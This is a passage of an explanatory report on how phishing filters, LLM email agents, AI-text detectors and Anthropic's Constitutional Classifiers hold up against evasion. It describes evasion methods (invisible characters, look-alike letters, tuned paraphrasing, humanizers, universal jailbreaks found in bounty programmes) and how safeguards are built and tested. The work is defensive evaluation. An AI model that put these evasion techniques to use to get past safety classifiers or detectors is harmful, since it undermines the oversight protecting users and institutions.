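$TP$ is the number of phishing messages the detector caught, $FN$ is the number it missed, $TN$ is the number of harmless messages it passed, and $FP$ is the number of harmless messages it flagged. A perfect detector scores 1, random guessing scores about 0, and a detector that is always wrong scores −1.

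A detector can't get a high MCC by flagging everything. On phishing written by the DeepSeek model, the XGBoost detector caught 87.8% and SecureNet only 7.4%, yet both had an MCC of 0.20. If half the test messages were phishing, XGBoost must have flagged about 72% of the harmless ones and SecureNet almost none.

The score also depends on how common phishing is. A filter with a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1% has an MCC of 0.98 when half the messages are malicious, but 0.30 when one in 1,000 is. The table shows the MCC for eight of the detectors.

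| Detector | Type | Phishing by people | Phishing by language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | Academic | 0.78 | 0.53 |
| ScamLLM | Academic | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| SpamAssassin | Industrial | 0.45 | 0.31 |
| Phishing Email Agent | Industrial | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Rspamd | Industrial | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| SpamScanner | Industrial | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| PiMRef | Academic | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| T5-Phishing | Academic | 0.08 | −0.04 |

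The other two, XGBoost and PhishingV3, also scored lower on machine-written phishing, so Phishing Email Agent was the only one of the ten detectors to improve. SecureNet, ScamLLM and SpamAssassin each lost about a third of their score, and the detectors whose scores changed little were poor to begin with.

How the phisher prompted the model also seemed to matter. Rspamd scored 0.33 on messages from plain requests and −0.04 on messages from prompts that gave the model a role, while SpamAssassin's score fell from 0.26 to 0.07. But the two groups came from different datasets, as did the human-written and machine-written messages, so the datasets may account for some of the differences.

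### The same phishing messages, rewritten in different ways

One part of the benchmark compares several ways of rewriting 1,600 phishing messages. One method mainly swaps words for synonyms, while another lets a language model rephrase the message freely as long as it keeps the names of people and organizations.

| Detector | MCC after synonym swaps | MCC after free rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| SecureNet | 0.74 | 0.46 |
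| PhishingV3 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| ScamLLM | 0.57 | 0.01 |
| Phishing Email Agent | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| SpamAssassin | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| XGBoost | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The remaining four detectors scored poorly on both. ScamLLM recognized phishing with swapped synonyms fairly well but was useless on the free rewrites, so a test limited to word swaps would have badly overstated its robustness. SpamAssassin did better on the free rewrites than on the synonym swaps, so no single method is the hardest for every filter.

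The phishing messages that SecureNet and PhishingV3 missed told the reader to visit a page about as often as the ones they caught, but were at least 30 percentage points less likely to mention a login or account, or to ask openly for information. These detectors seem to have relied on the usual wording of phishing requests, which a phisher can change while still getting the reader to click.

SecureNet's results also depended on which language model wrote the phishing emails. With the same prompts, its MCC was 0.64 on Llama's emails and 0.20 on DeepSeek's. A developer who tests a filter on one model's emails can't assume it will work on another's. A phisher who tried several models and kept the emails that got through would succeed more often than these averages suggest.

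### Laboratory tests of rephrasing and spelling correction

Toth, Gruschka and Bisztray (2025), in *The Phish, The Spam, and The Valid*, tested language models as detectors. They had a model write six versions of each of 3,300 emails, for a total of 23,100 with the originals. Given only the subject and body, Qwen-2.5-72B classified 1,190 phishing emails as legitimate and was less accurate on the rewritten emails than on the originals. Gemini-3.1-Pro missed only 33 phishing emails and was no worse on the rewrites, but it flagged 398 legitimate emails as phishing, compared with Qwen's 29.

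Adding the sender, links and attachment names to the text cut Gemini's false alarms to 215 and its missed phishing emails to 13. This supports using more than the text, but the test probably made the extra information unrealistically helpful. A language model invented many of the links, and it was told to give phishing emails deceptive addresses and allowed to give legitimate emails real ones.

Spelling correction takes far fewer resources, but it addresses a different attack. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) corrected misspellings and separated joined words before classification. They used DeepWordBug to add typing errors to about 500 phishing emails. Their best classifier without the correction step, a small neural network, recognized only 18% of the emails that had fooled it when they resubmitted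 them. With the correction step, the figure was 89%. But the attack had searched for errors without that step in place, so it was not adapted to the defence.

The correction step also increased false alarms. On 22,458 legitimate and 4,491 phishing emails from later years than the training data, the network's true positive rate rose from 90.1% to 93.1%. The reported precision implies that its false positive rate rose from about 3.6% to 5.5%. The network caught about 136 more phishing emails and wrongly flagged about 435 more legitimate ones.

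Kulal and colleagues also tested the network on 88 phishing emails written by ChatGPT and Llama. It caught all of them with the correction step and 97.7% without it. This is weak evidence of robustness to rewriting. The sample was small, and the legitimate emails all came from one company, Enron, and dated from 2002 or earlier, so a classifier could learn to recognize Enron's correspondence and flag everything else.

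*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (Tang and Li, 2025) found that filters built on BERT and GPT-2 were vulnerable to spam with added words typical of legitimate mail. The filters read only the first 32 tokens of each message, so a sentence added at the start could push much of the spam past that limit. A filter that read the whole email would not have that weakness.

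All of these were laboratory classifiers or general-purpose language models. Toth and colleagues mention one test of filters in use, a 2024 study by Afane and colleagues that included Gmail's spam filter and the commercial filter Proofpoint. That study found that detection accuracy dropped substantially when a language model rephrased the phishing emails.

### Email agents that depend on their instructions

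Some email assistants use a language model to read incoming mail and decide whether to follow a link. The operator controls the model through a system prompt, standing instructions that users don't normally see. In *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), Litvak tested 11 models with 10 system prompts on 1,000 phishing and 1,000 legitimate emails. The emails were all synthetic, but the phishing links were real. The table gives averages across the models for four of the prompts.

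| System prompt | Phishing let through | Legitimate emails blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Put security first | 7% | 57% |
| Balance security and usefulness | 30% | 30% |
| Minimal instructions | 43% | 23% |
| Put efficiency first | 55% | 26% |

GPT-4o-mini's results varied most. It let through less than 1% of phishing emails when prompted to put security first, but 97% when prompted to put efficiency first. The security-first setting was also impractical because it blocked about 83% of legitimate emails.

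Litvak gave GPT-4o-mini a more specific instruction, to check whether the sender's address and the link used the same domain. It then caught 93.7% of phishing emails and blocked 3.8% of legitimate ones, but caught only 30.1% of the 73 phishing emails that used the same domain for both. A phisher can register such a domain for about $10 a year. Across all 11 models, the average catch rate on these emails was 43.1% with the domain rule and 81.2% with minimal instructions, so the rule led most models to miss other warning signs.

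The low false positive rate was also misleading, because the sender's domain matched the link's domain in 98.4% of the legitimate emails. Real senders often link to a shared document or a video call on another company's site. GPT-4o-mini blocked 72 of 100 legitimate emails with such links.

Litvak then told the models that they could block an email with matching domains if something else looked suspicious. GPT-4o-mini now caught 76.7% of the 73 difficult emails and blocked 8.2% of legitimate mail, but Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked 67.6% of legitimate mail with the same prompt. An operator therefore has to test the model and the prompt together, and test again after changing either.

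### The text classifier as one part of a filter

An email provider can judge a message by more than its text. A typical filter first uses the SPF, DKIM and DMARC standards to check whether the message comes from the domain it claims. It then checks the reputation of the sender and the links, including whether a domain is new or has appeared in earlier attacks. A text classifier adds its score, and reports from users help the provider catch later copies. Many filters add up points from such checks and flag a message when the total passes a threshold.

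Each check covers some of the others' weaknesses. Litvak found that GPT-4o-mini described a domain registered by an attacker as "established", a mistake that looking up the domain's age could have prevented. Authentication doesn't stop a phisher who sends mail from their own domain, and Liu and colleagues found that only 10% of the phishing emails in one public collection forged the sender's address.

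PiMRef, a detector by Liu and colleagues, combines the text with the sender's address. It identifies whom the sender claims to be, looks up the domains that person or organization uses, and flags the email if the address doesn't match and the sender asks the reader to do something. A phisher who impersonates PayPal can reword everything else but still has to suggest that the email is from PayPal. In their tests, PiMRef caught 86.4% of 14,672 personalized phishing emails written by language models, with a false positive rate of 0.81%, and took about 0.05 seconds per email.

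That result is hard to reconcile with PiMRef's MCC of 0.08 in the benchmark of ten detectors. One likely reason for the difference is that PiMRef needs a genuine sender address, and the benchmark's researchers acknowledge that their data lacked signals a working filter would have.

### RETVec in Gmail

Google (2023) made Gmail's spam classifier more robust and cheaper to run by replacing the component that turns words into numbers with one called RETVec. Many classifiers look up words or word fragments in a fixed vocabulary, so a misspelling can change the input completely. RETVec works from a word's characters, and it is trained on altered spellings to give "fr3e" and "free" similar numbers. This helps against look-alike characters and deliberate typos.

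According to Google, the change improved the spam detection rate by 38%, reduced the false positive rate by 19.4%, and cut the classifier's use of TPUs, Google's AI chips, by 83%. The classifier needed less computing because RETVec's word model has only about 200,000 parameters and Google could also shrink the rest of the classifier without losing accuracy. Certified classifiers need more computing because they vote over thousands of altered copies of each input.

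Google gave only relative changes. *Android Central's Gmail is now much better at detecting spam following major upgrade* adds that the share of spam the classifier missed fell by nearly 18%. If $d$ is the old detection rate and both figures come from the same test, then

$$1 - 1.38\,d = 0.82\,(1 - d)$$

which gives $d \approx 0.32$. The classifier would have gone from catching about 32% of spam to about 44%. Gmail as a whole catches far more than that, and Tang and Li repeat a figure of 99.9% for Google's spam detection. The two are compatible if Google tested the classifier on difficult messages that other checks had missed, though it did not describe the test.

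Google also didn't report how much of the improvement came from resisting disguised words, or how the new classifier handled an adaptive attack. RETVec's resistance to misspellings doesn't help against a fluent email that a language model wrote from scratch.

### Phishing that the other checks miss

Relying on several checks helps because a phisher has to get past all of them. If sender and link checks miss 10% of phishing and the text classifier misses 30%, combining them reduces the misses to 3%, provided their mistakes are independent. But phishers can choose methods that defeat the sender and link checks every time, and then the filter misses 30%, the same as the text classifier alone.

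Some attackers send phishing emails from a real account they have taken over. The email comes from the right domain, the sender has a good reputation, and the recipient may have written to that address before. If the email asks an accountant to pay an invoice into a new bank account, there may be no link to check. PiMRef doesn't flag it, because the claimed sender matches the domain. Liu and colleagues say that these cases require other signals, such as a change in the sender's usual behavior, or rules for approving payments.

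Phishers can also put a fake login page on a trusted service such as Google Docs, which a provider can't block entirely. *Enhancing Phishing Email Identification with Large Language Models* (2025) found that shortened links got past language models for a similar reason, since the visible address belonged to a well-known company. The same models tended to classify phishing emails as legitimate when they mentioned the recipient's name, job and employer.

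User reports come too late to protect the first recipients. They also help less when every recipient gets a different message, although a shared link can still connect the messages. Training people to spot phishing may not compensate for these limits. Litvak cites a 2025 experiment by Rozema and Davis in which training did not significantly reduce clicks on phishing links among 12,511 employees.

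A text classifier doesn't need to stop every phishing email on its own, but it does need to work on the ones that sender and link checks miss. A provider should measure the classifier's true and false positive rates separately on emails that pass those checks, including phishing emails newly rewritten by several language models. An average over all phishing would mostly reflect messages that the other checks already catch.

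## Detectors of AI-written text: the cost to honest writers

A detector of AI-written text judges a student's essay or a job application by the text alone, whereas an email filter can also check the sender's address and links. A false positive can lead to an accusation of cheating. Shill and Nandi (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, found that some detectors flagged up to 100% of human-written documents after a change invisible to readers. Most evaluations miss such errors because they alter only the machine-written text.

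### How detectors score a text

Likelihood-based detectors exploit the tendency of language models to choose probable words. The simplest runs a text of $n$ tokens through a language model and averages the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token:

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

A high average log-probability means the text was easy for a language model to predict, which the detector treats as evidence that a machine wrote it. Log-rank is a similar measure that uses each token's position in the model's list of likely next tokens. Both can mistake formulaic human prose for machine text. Binoculars is designed to correct for this by comparing how well one language model predicts the text with how well it predicts a second model's next-token predictions. Fast-DetectGPT compares the text with alternatives that a model might have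 written at the same points.

Trained detectors learn from text labelled as human-written or machine-written. RADAR, which is unrelated to the fake-news detector of the same name, was trained in competition with a paraphrasing model. Pangram, a commercial detector, is also a trained classifier.

### Why a better AUROC can mean worse detection

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text scores higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

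AUROC averages over all possible thresholds, but a school has to pick one, and it needs one that flags few honest essays. The true positive rate at a low false positive rate, usually 1%, is therefore more useful. The two measures can move in opposite directions. When Shill and Nandi paraphrased machine-written text, Binoculars' AUROC rose from 0.854 to 0.935, while its detection rate at a 1% false positive rate fell from 74% to 68%. Both changes were statistically significant.

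Paraphrasing can raise a detector's AUROC even as the detector catches fewer machine-written texts. In an invented example, 100 human texts have the scores 1 to 100, one each, and the detector flags any text that scores above 99.5, which includes one human text. Of ten machine-written texts, seven score above 100 and three score 20.5, higher than 20 of the human texts. The detector catches 70% of the machine-written texts, and its AUROC is $(7 \times 1 + 3 \times 0.2)/10 = 0.76$. After paraphrasing, six score above 100 and four score 80.5. The AUROC rises to $(6 \times 1 + 4 \times 0.8)/10 = 0.92$, but the detector now catches only 60%.

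Binoculars detected some machine text very poorly before paraphrasing. It separated ChatGPT's writing from human writing perfectly, but its AUROC on one setting of MPT, an older open model, was 0.430, worse than guessing. Paraphrasing replaces such a model's wording with the paraphraser's, which may be easier for Binoculars to detect. The choice of language models in a test changed most detectors' results more than any attack did.

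### Altering the human text as well

Shill and Nandi tested nine openly available detectors on two collections of English text, RAID and DetectRL. They took 1,440 human and 720 machine-written documents from each collection. They used half of the unaltered human documents to set each detector's threshold at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. They then applied the same alterations to human and machine-written documents, eleven kinds on RAID and seven on DetectRL, which makes 162 combinations of detector and alteration.

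Altering only the machine text, as most evaluations do, appeared to raise AUROC in 39 of the 162 combinations, and 31 of those rises were statistically significant. Altering both the human and the machine text produced no significant gain in any combination. The table gives some of the results.

| Detector | Alteration | AUROC, no changes | AUROC, machine text altered | AUROC, both altered | Altered human texts flagged |
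|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | Paraphrase | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 14% |
| Binoculars | Invisible characters | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.65 | 62% |
| Log-likelihood | Invisible characters | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 98% |
| Lastde | Look-alike letters | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 71% |
| Log-rank (DetectRL) | Invisible characters | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 100% |
| RADAR (DetectRL) | Back-translation | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 37% |
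| Binoculars | Synonyms | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0% |

On RAID, the log-likelihood detector caught 21% of unaltered machine text and 95% after invisible characters were inserted, but it also flagged 98% of human documents with the same characters. A likely reason is that the characters appear so often that a language model soon assigns them high probability, which makes any text containing them look predictable.

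Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged more human-written documents containing invisible characters when it used a more capable language model. The share rose from 2% with GPT-Neo, which has 2.7 billion parameters, to 99.9% with Falcon-7B. An operator who upgrades the underlying model therefore has to retest the detector's false positive rate.

These extreme figures don't estimate the risk to an ordinary student. The attack broke up every sequence of three characters in a document. An honest writer might paste in a few invisible characters from a web page but is unlikely to put them throughout an essay, though someone who wanted to get the writer into trouble could. More ordinary variations, such as misspellings, British instead of American spelling, missing articles and extra paragraph breaks, left the false positive rate at 2% or less for every detector. Polishing by a language model raised it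 to between 5% and 14% on DetectRL.

If a language model has polished or paraphrased a student's essay, a school that bans AI may consider the flag correct, while one that allows help with wording will consider it a false accusation. Of the 31 significant gains that disappeared, 13 came from paraphrasing or back-translation. The other 18 came from changes to characters, spacing or paragraph breaks, which leave no doubt that a human wrote the text.

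Mislabelled test data can also distort the false positive rate. Shill and Nandi found that 336 of the 1,008 "human" texts in one of DetectRL's prepared test sets were machine-written, so they went back to the original source texts. A detector that correctly flagged those 336 texts would have appeared to misclassify a third of the human texts.

### What cleaning the input repairs

Several of these attacks fail if the operator cleans the text before scoring it. In Shill and Nandi's tests, deleting invisible characters fully restored every detector's performance, and collapsing repeated spaces restored detection to between 90% and 100% of its original level. Cleaning also protects honest writers, because it removes the invisible characters that caused the false flags.

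Look-alike letters are harder to repair because the operator needs a table that maps each one to the ordinary letter it resembles. A table with 47 entries, mostly Cyrillic and Greek, restored detection on RAID to between 86% and 104% of its level on unaltered text, without raising any detector's false positive rate on clean human text.

A much larger table, the Unicode standard's list of 1,861 characters that resemble basic Latin ones, did more harm. It reversed 99.9% of the substitutions on RAID, hardly more than the small table's 99.3%, but it also changed 15% of the unattacked documents, compared with 3% for the small table. Some of its conversions introduce errors, such as turning a look-alike capital I into a lowercase l. With this table applied, four of the nine detectors flagged more clean human text.

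The small table worked well on RAID because it covers the substitutions RAID's attack uses. On DetectRL it reversed only 61.8% of the look-alikes, while the larger table reversed 98.0%. An attacker who knows the small table can choose characters outside it, so an operator has to weigh the look-alikes it misses against the damage a larger table does to ordinary text.

Cleaning can't undo synonym swaps, because the new words are as legitimate as the old ones. Swapping about a fifth of the words cut Binoculars' detection rate from 74% to 30%. The swaps did not increase false accusations, because they made human text look more human too. Shill and Nandi describe the swaps as preserving meaning, based on an automatic similarity score of 0.917, but Chiang and Lee found that this kind of score does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. Even if a bad synonym changes the meaning, though, the text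 is still machine-written, and the swap still helps it evade detection, provided the person submitting it can accept the result.

Shill and Nandi also tried paraphrasing every incoming text before scoring it, hoping to overwrite an attacker's changes. This lowered Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC on unattacked text from 0.95 to 0.81, because the paraphrases reflected the paraphraser's style more than the original author's.

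### Short answers

A detector that averages over tokens has less to average in a short text, so its scores vary more. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, worked out what this does to a threshold set on longer passages. If the threshold gives a false positive rate $\alpha$ at a length of $n_0$ tokens, the rate at $n$ tokens is approximately

$$\alpha(n) = 1 - \Phi\left(z_{1-\alpha}\sqrt{n/n_0}\right)$$

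where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $z_{1-\alpha}$ is the point below which a share $1-\alpha$ of that distribution lies. For a rate of 1%, $z_{0.99}$ is 2.326. At a quarter of the original length the square root is one half, which gives $1 - \Phi(1.163)$, or about 12.2%.

The formula assumes that human texts have the same average score at every length, which is true for Binoculars. With its threshold set to flag 5% of human passages of 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words), Binoculars flagged 16.7% of those with 50 tokens and 29.4% of those with 10. The log-likelihood detector flagged only 1.0% at 10 tokens. Words at the start of a text are harder for a language model to predict because it has little context, and this makes short passages look human. The detector therefore flags few honest writers of short passages, but it also misses nearly all short machine text.

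Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the average false positive rate back to 5% for every detector and length. But Binoculars then caught only 10.5% of machine text at 10 tokens, 21.6% at 50 and 59.1% at 200. Janga and Zhan therefore add a rule that returns "not enough text" wherever a detector catches too little to be useful. When they required a detector to catch 80% of machine text, the rule withheld a verdict at every length tested, even with an allowed false positive rate of 5% rather than a stricter 1%.

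A trained detector may do better. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of Kazakh text, reports that matching thresholds to text length cut false positives on 50-word excerpts from 5.6% to 1.5%, while the detector still caught 79.4% of machine-written excerpts. But training alone doesn't prevent false positives. In Shill and Nandi's tests, RADAR seemed to improve on short texts, but it flagged 61% of 50-word human texts as machine-written.

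Matching the length doesn't ensure fairness between kinds of writing either. One log-likelihood threshold for 50-token passages flagged 13.2% of human text from Wikipedia and 0.8% from news. A school that sets its threshold on a mixture of subjects could see a similar difference between departments.

### Paraphrases tuned to get past detectors

Ordinary paraphrasing does not reliably evade detection. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) found that it increased detection at the 1% threshold by 15% for Fast-DetectGPT and 9% for RADAR. *Detecting the Machine* (2026) reports that light rewording never lowered AUROC and that heavy rewriting only partly evaded detectors.

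Paraphrases tuned against a detector are much more effective. Those of Cheng and colleagues cut detection by an average of 87.88% across eight detectors, most of which were not used in the tuning. *StealthRL* (Ranganath and Ramesh, 2026) reports a smaller effect for a version of the same attack, which lowered the average detection rate of four detectors from 45.0% to 21.7%. The paper's own attack, also called StealthRL, lowered it to 2.4%.

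Figures quoted for StealthRL differ because they cover different detectors and thresholds. RoBERTa, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars each caught 0.2% of its texts. Including MAGE, which caught 8.9%, raises the average to the 2.4% given in the current version of the paper. MAGE may do less well elsewhere, because its developers released it with the collection of texts used in the test. If the operator accepts a false positive rate of 5%, the average for all four detectors rises to 7.6%.

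StealthRL's paraphrases evaded detectors but also preserved less of the original meaning. They averaged 0.316 on an automatic test of whether the original and the paraphrase imply each other, compared with 0.967 for ordinary paraphrases. Ranganath and Ramesh therefore treat StealthRL as a stress test, not as a substitute for a good paraphrase.

Commercial "humanizers", which rewrite AI text so that detectors will classify it as human, have a similar weakness. Wang, Zhu and Chen examined eleven of them in *Humanized but Still True?* (2026). Each changed or dropped at least one number, name or quoted phrase in 35% to 65% of the documents that contained any. Most of the changes were to quoted phrases, and many of those did not make the text false. A student who uses such a tool still has to check its output, but that takes less time than writing the essay.

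### Commercial detectors and AI editing

Shill and Nandi's nine detectors were all open, and the leading commercial products make far fewer errors on unaltered human text. In June 2026, Epoch AI, a research organization, tested three commercial detectors on 495 passages of about 500 words, all published before 2022. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, of which 16 were fiction. All three caught at least 99% of the text that current models wrote from a simple prompt, but they missed 10% to 18% when the models imitated a particular author. *IdeaLens* (2026) reports a larger test, in which Pangram flagged none of 10,000 web pages from 2019.

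In a study of non-native writers, *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) got very different results. They ran 13 open detectors at their default settings on academic manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, supplied by the editing company where Jeong works. Log-rank flagged 100% of the manuscripts, RADAR 88.3%, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2% and Binoculars 0.0%. Professional human editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's rate to 31.6% but lowered MAGE's from 16.7% to 7.6%, although the writers and the content had not changed.

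A false positive rate of 0.0% may only mean that the detector rarely flags anything. Wang and colleagues found that Binoculars' default threshold flagged almost no AI text in their own data. Conversely, a detector that flags everything may rank texts sensibly but have a badly chosen threshold.

The commercial detectors have more trouble with text that a person wrote and a language model then edited. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on versions of 306 research-paper abstracts from 2013 to 2015, before such editing was possible. The table gives the share of each version that the detectors flagged.

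| Version of the abstract | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% |
| Original, reworded by Gemini | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Written by Gemini from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |
| All AI versions, after a humanizer | 1.5% | 4.0% |

Someone who has a model improve their own wording is thus far more likely to be flagged than someone who has it write everything and then uses a humanizer. Karr and colleagues describe the rewording as a stand-in for help that guidelines allow, which is generous, because the model was allowed to rewrite whole sentences and was told to make them sound more human. The figures are therefore weak evidence about simple grammar correction.

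In other tests, detectors still caught most humanized text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, found this for Pangram with a different humanizer. In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026), GPTZero labelled 86.7% of one set of humanized AI reviews as AI. The outcome depends on the humanizer, the kind of text and the detector's version, so a school can't assume last year's result still holds.

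Detectors are also hard to evaluate on recent writing because there is no reliable record of which texts were written with AI. Pangram flagged 14.9% of the original abstracts from 2023 to 2025, with rates ranging from 2.1% in chemistry to 26.6% in theology. Some of those authors had probably used AI, so the figures could reflect correct detection, bias against certain kinds of prose, or both.

### What a school or employer can do with a score

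Small error rates add up when a detector checks every essay. At a false positive rate of 1%, a student who submits 40 essays has a 33% chance of at least one false flag if the errors are independent. In practice the errors probably cluster, so a few students whose style resembles machine text get flagged repeatedly. A detector that makes no errors in 10,000 pages could still have a true false positive rate of up to about 0.03%. A university that checked 200,000 essays a year would then accuse at most about 60 honest writers, compared with 2,000 at a rate of 1%. As with rare threats in email, the share of flags that are wrong grows as cheating becomes less common.

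Jabarian and Imas recommend that an institution decide on the highest false positive rate it will accept, then set the threshold to match. In their tests, Pangram was the only detector that met a limit of 0.5% without losing accuracy. They expect that a strict limit in education would make flags on AI-assisted writing unlikely, though the detector might then miss more AI-generated text. Results from Karr and colleagues suggest such flags could remain common. Raising Pangram's threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 reduced the share of reworded recent abstracts it flagged only from 85.1% to 79.8%. Even with a stricter threshold, the score still measures how AI-like the wording is, so it can't show who did the thinking.

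The evidence supports using a good commercial detector on long, unaided prose as a reason to look further, but not punishing anyone on the score alone. Karr and colleagues want schools to examine drafts and revision histories and to ask the author to explain the work. Schools should not use detectors to judge short answers, and a school that permits AI editing can't treat a flag as evidence that a student broke the rules.

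An appeal is a poor substitute for these checks because it puts the burden on the student. Wallace (2026), in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, describes a Houston student who had to appeal to overturn an F for alleged AI use. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, argues for assessing how students develop and defend their work. Goldbach, who used to build plagiarism detectors, points out that a hearing can examine the source of a copied passage, whereas an AI detector provides only a number. Assessing the process takes more staff time, but it is also effective against students who use humanizers.

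Job applicants have even less protection, since an employer can reject them without saying that a detector was involved. Detectors also differ greatly in accuracy. On 192 résumés from before 2020 and AI-written counterparts, Pangram had an AUROC of 1.0000, while an open RoBERTa detector scored between 0.40 and 0.53, which is close to chance. But each of those résumés was written entirely by a person or entirely by AI, and many applicants now use a language model to polish a true account of their own experience. A flag doesn't show that anything in the résumé is false. An employer who needs to know how well someone writes unaided can learn more from a short supervised exercise.

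## Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers: a filter in production use

A chatbot's operator has more information than a school checking an essay, because it sees the user's request as well as the reply and can inspect the internal state of the model writing it. It can also stop a reply partway through. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built a filter called Constitutional Classifiers to stop Claude from helping anyone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that the second version adds roughly 1% to a model's computing costs and refuses 0.05% of requests. Testers competing for cash rewards had found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts.

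### Attackers who need many answers

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*) designed the first version of the filter to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a subject. They assume a non-expert attacker who needs detailed help with many steps and can't tell when an answer is wrong, so getting one question answered is of limited use to that person.

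Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. An attacker must complete $N$ steps in a row. Each step succeeds 95% of the time with a full answer and 50% of the time with a half-detailed one. Based on their most successful tester, they assume that the filter lets through full answers for 60% of the steps and half-detailed ones for the rest. The chance of completing a step is then $0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.77$, so the filter reduces the chance of completing the whole process by a factor of

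$$\left(\frac{0.95}{0.77}\right)^{N}$$

This is about 8 for 10 steps and about 36,000 for 50. The formula assumes the steps are independent, but a real attacker could ask follow-up questions and repeat a failed step. The benefit for long processes is therefore probably much smaller than calculated.

### Training data from written rules

The "constitution" is a list of rules describing permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and restricted content, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and replies for each category. Software then translates and paraphrases these texts or rewrites them in the style of known jailbreaks, and another language model invents new attacks. The developers also add harmless requests written by contractors, to limit false alarms.

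Anthropic can update the filter quickly by editing a rule and generating new training examples, although someone still has to notice the new kind of attack first. ContiGuard, the toxic-comment detector, needed thousands of labelled comments for each new way of disguising a comment.

The first version used two language models that Anthropic had trained further as classifiers. One read the request. The other read the reply as Claude wrote it and estimated after every token whether the complete reply would be harmful. If the score passed a threshold, the classifier stopped the reply. In an automated test with 10,000 replies to jailbreak prompts, it stopped 117 only after they had revealed harmful information.

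### Rewards for breaking the first version

Sharma and colleagues used HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws, to recruit people to attack a prototype. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively took part over two months. Participants could earn up to $15,000 for finding a single jailbreak that got answers to ten questions. A language model compared each answer with what Claude wrote without safeguards, and an answer counted if it had at least half the detail. Participants knew how the filter was built and could resubmit after learning which answers had counted.

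The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the task and submitted 113 reports, none of which answered all ten questions. Anthropic paid $95,000, mostly for partial successes. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so it was far from usable.

A later version with rules only about chemical weapons raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000. Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the increase was not statistically significant. When Sharma and colleagues used the same methods with the broader rules from the red-teaming, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. In an automated test, the chemical-weapons version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The bounty programme had tested only the prototype, so its results didn't show that a filter adding so few refusals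 could withstand determined attackers.

A public demonstration in February 2025, also about chemical weapons, had a less favourable result. In one week, the 339 participants who got an answer to at least one of the eight questions made more than 300,000 attempts. Four of them got answers to all eight, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

Anthropic points out that the demonstration graded answers automatically, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions to find out whether they worked. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In production, it could retrain them and investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the filter. But real attackers can take longer than a week and have no reason to report what they find.

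### Judging the reply together with the request

Further testing exposed weaknesses that came from checking the request and the reply separately, since a reply can look harmless without the request. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) replaced the two classifiers with one "exchange classifier" that checks both together. This took about 50% more compute, because a larger model now processed the replies.

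To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues built a cascade in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger, more accurate classifier. The small classifier can raise many false alarms because an alarm triggers a second check, not a refusal. But a harmful exchange that it misses never reaches the larger classifier, so they set its threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests. At that threshold, about 10% of traffic went to the larger classifier.

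The small classifier costs about a third as much per exchange as the large one. If the large one costs 1 unit, the average cost per exchange is

$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.1 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it. The cascade cost 5.4 times less than the exchange classifier, though newer models and better engineering contributed much of that saving. OpenAI uses a similar arrangement, according to Cunningham and colleagues, but its first stage only checks whether a conversation concerns a dangerous subject, such as biology.

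### Linear probes

Since most of the remaining cost came from screening harmless exchanges, the next step was to make the first stage almost free. As a language model processes each token, its layers compute long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a very simple classifier that reads these numbers and estimates the probability that the exchange is harmful:

$$p_t = \sigma(W^{\top}\psi_t + b)$$

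Here $\psi_t$ contains the activations from all layers at token $t$, $W$ holds a learned weight for each activation, and $b$ is a learned constant. The function $\sigma$ turns the weighted sum, or logit, into a probability.

The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds only the weighted sum. For the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this sum takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

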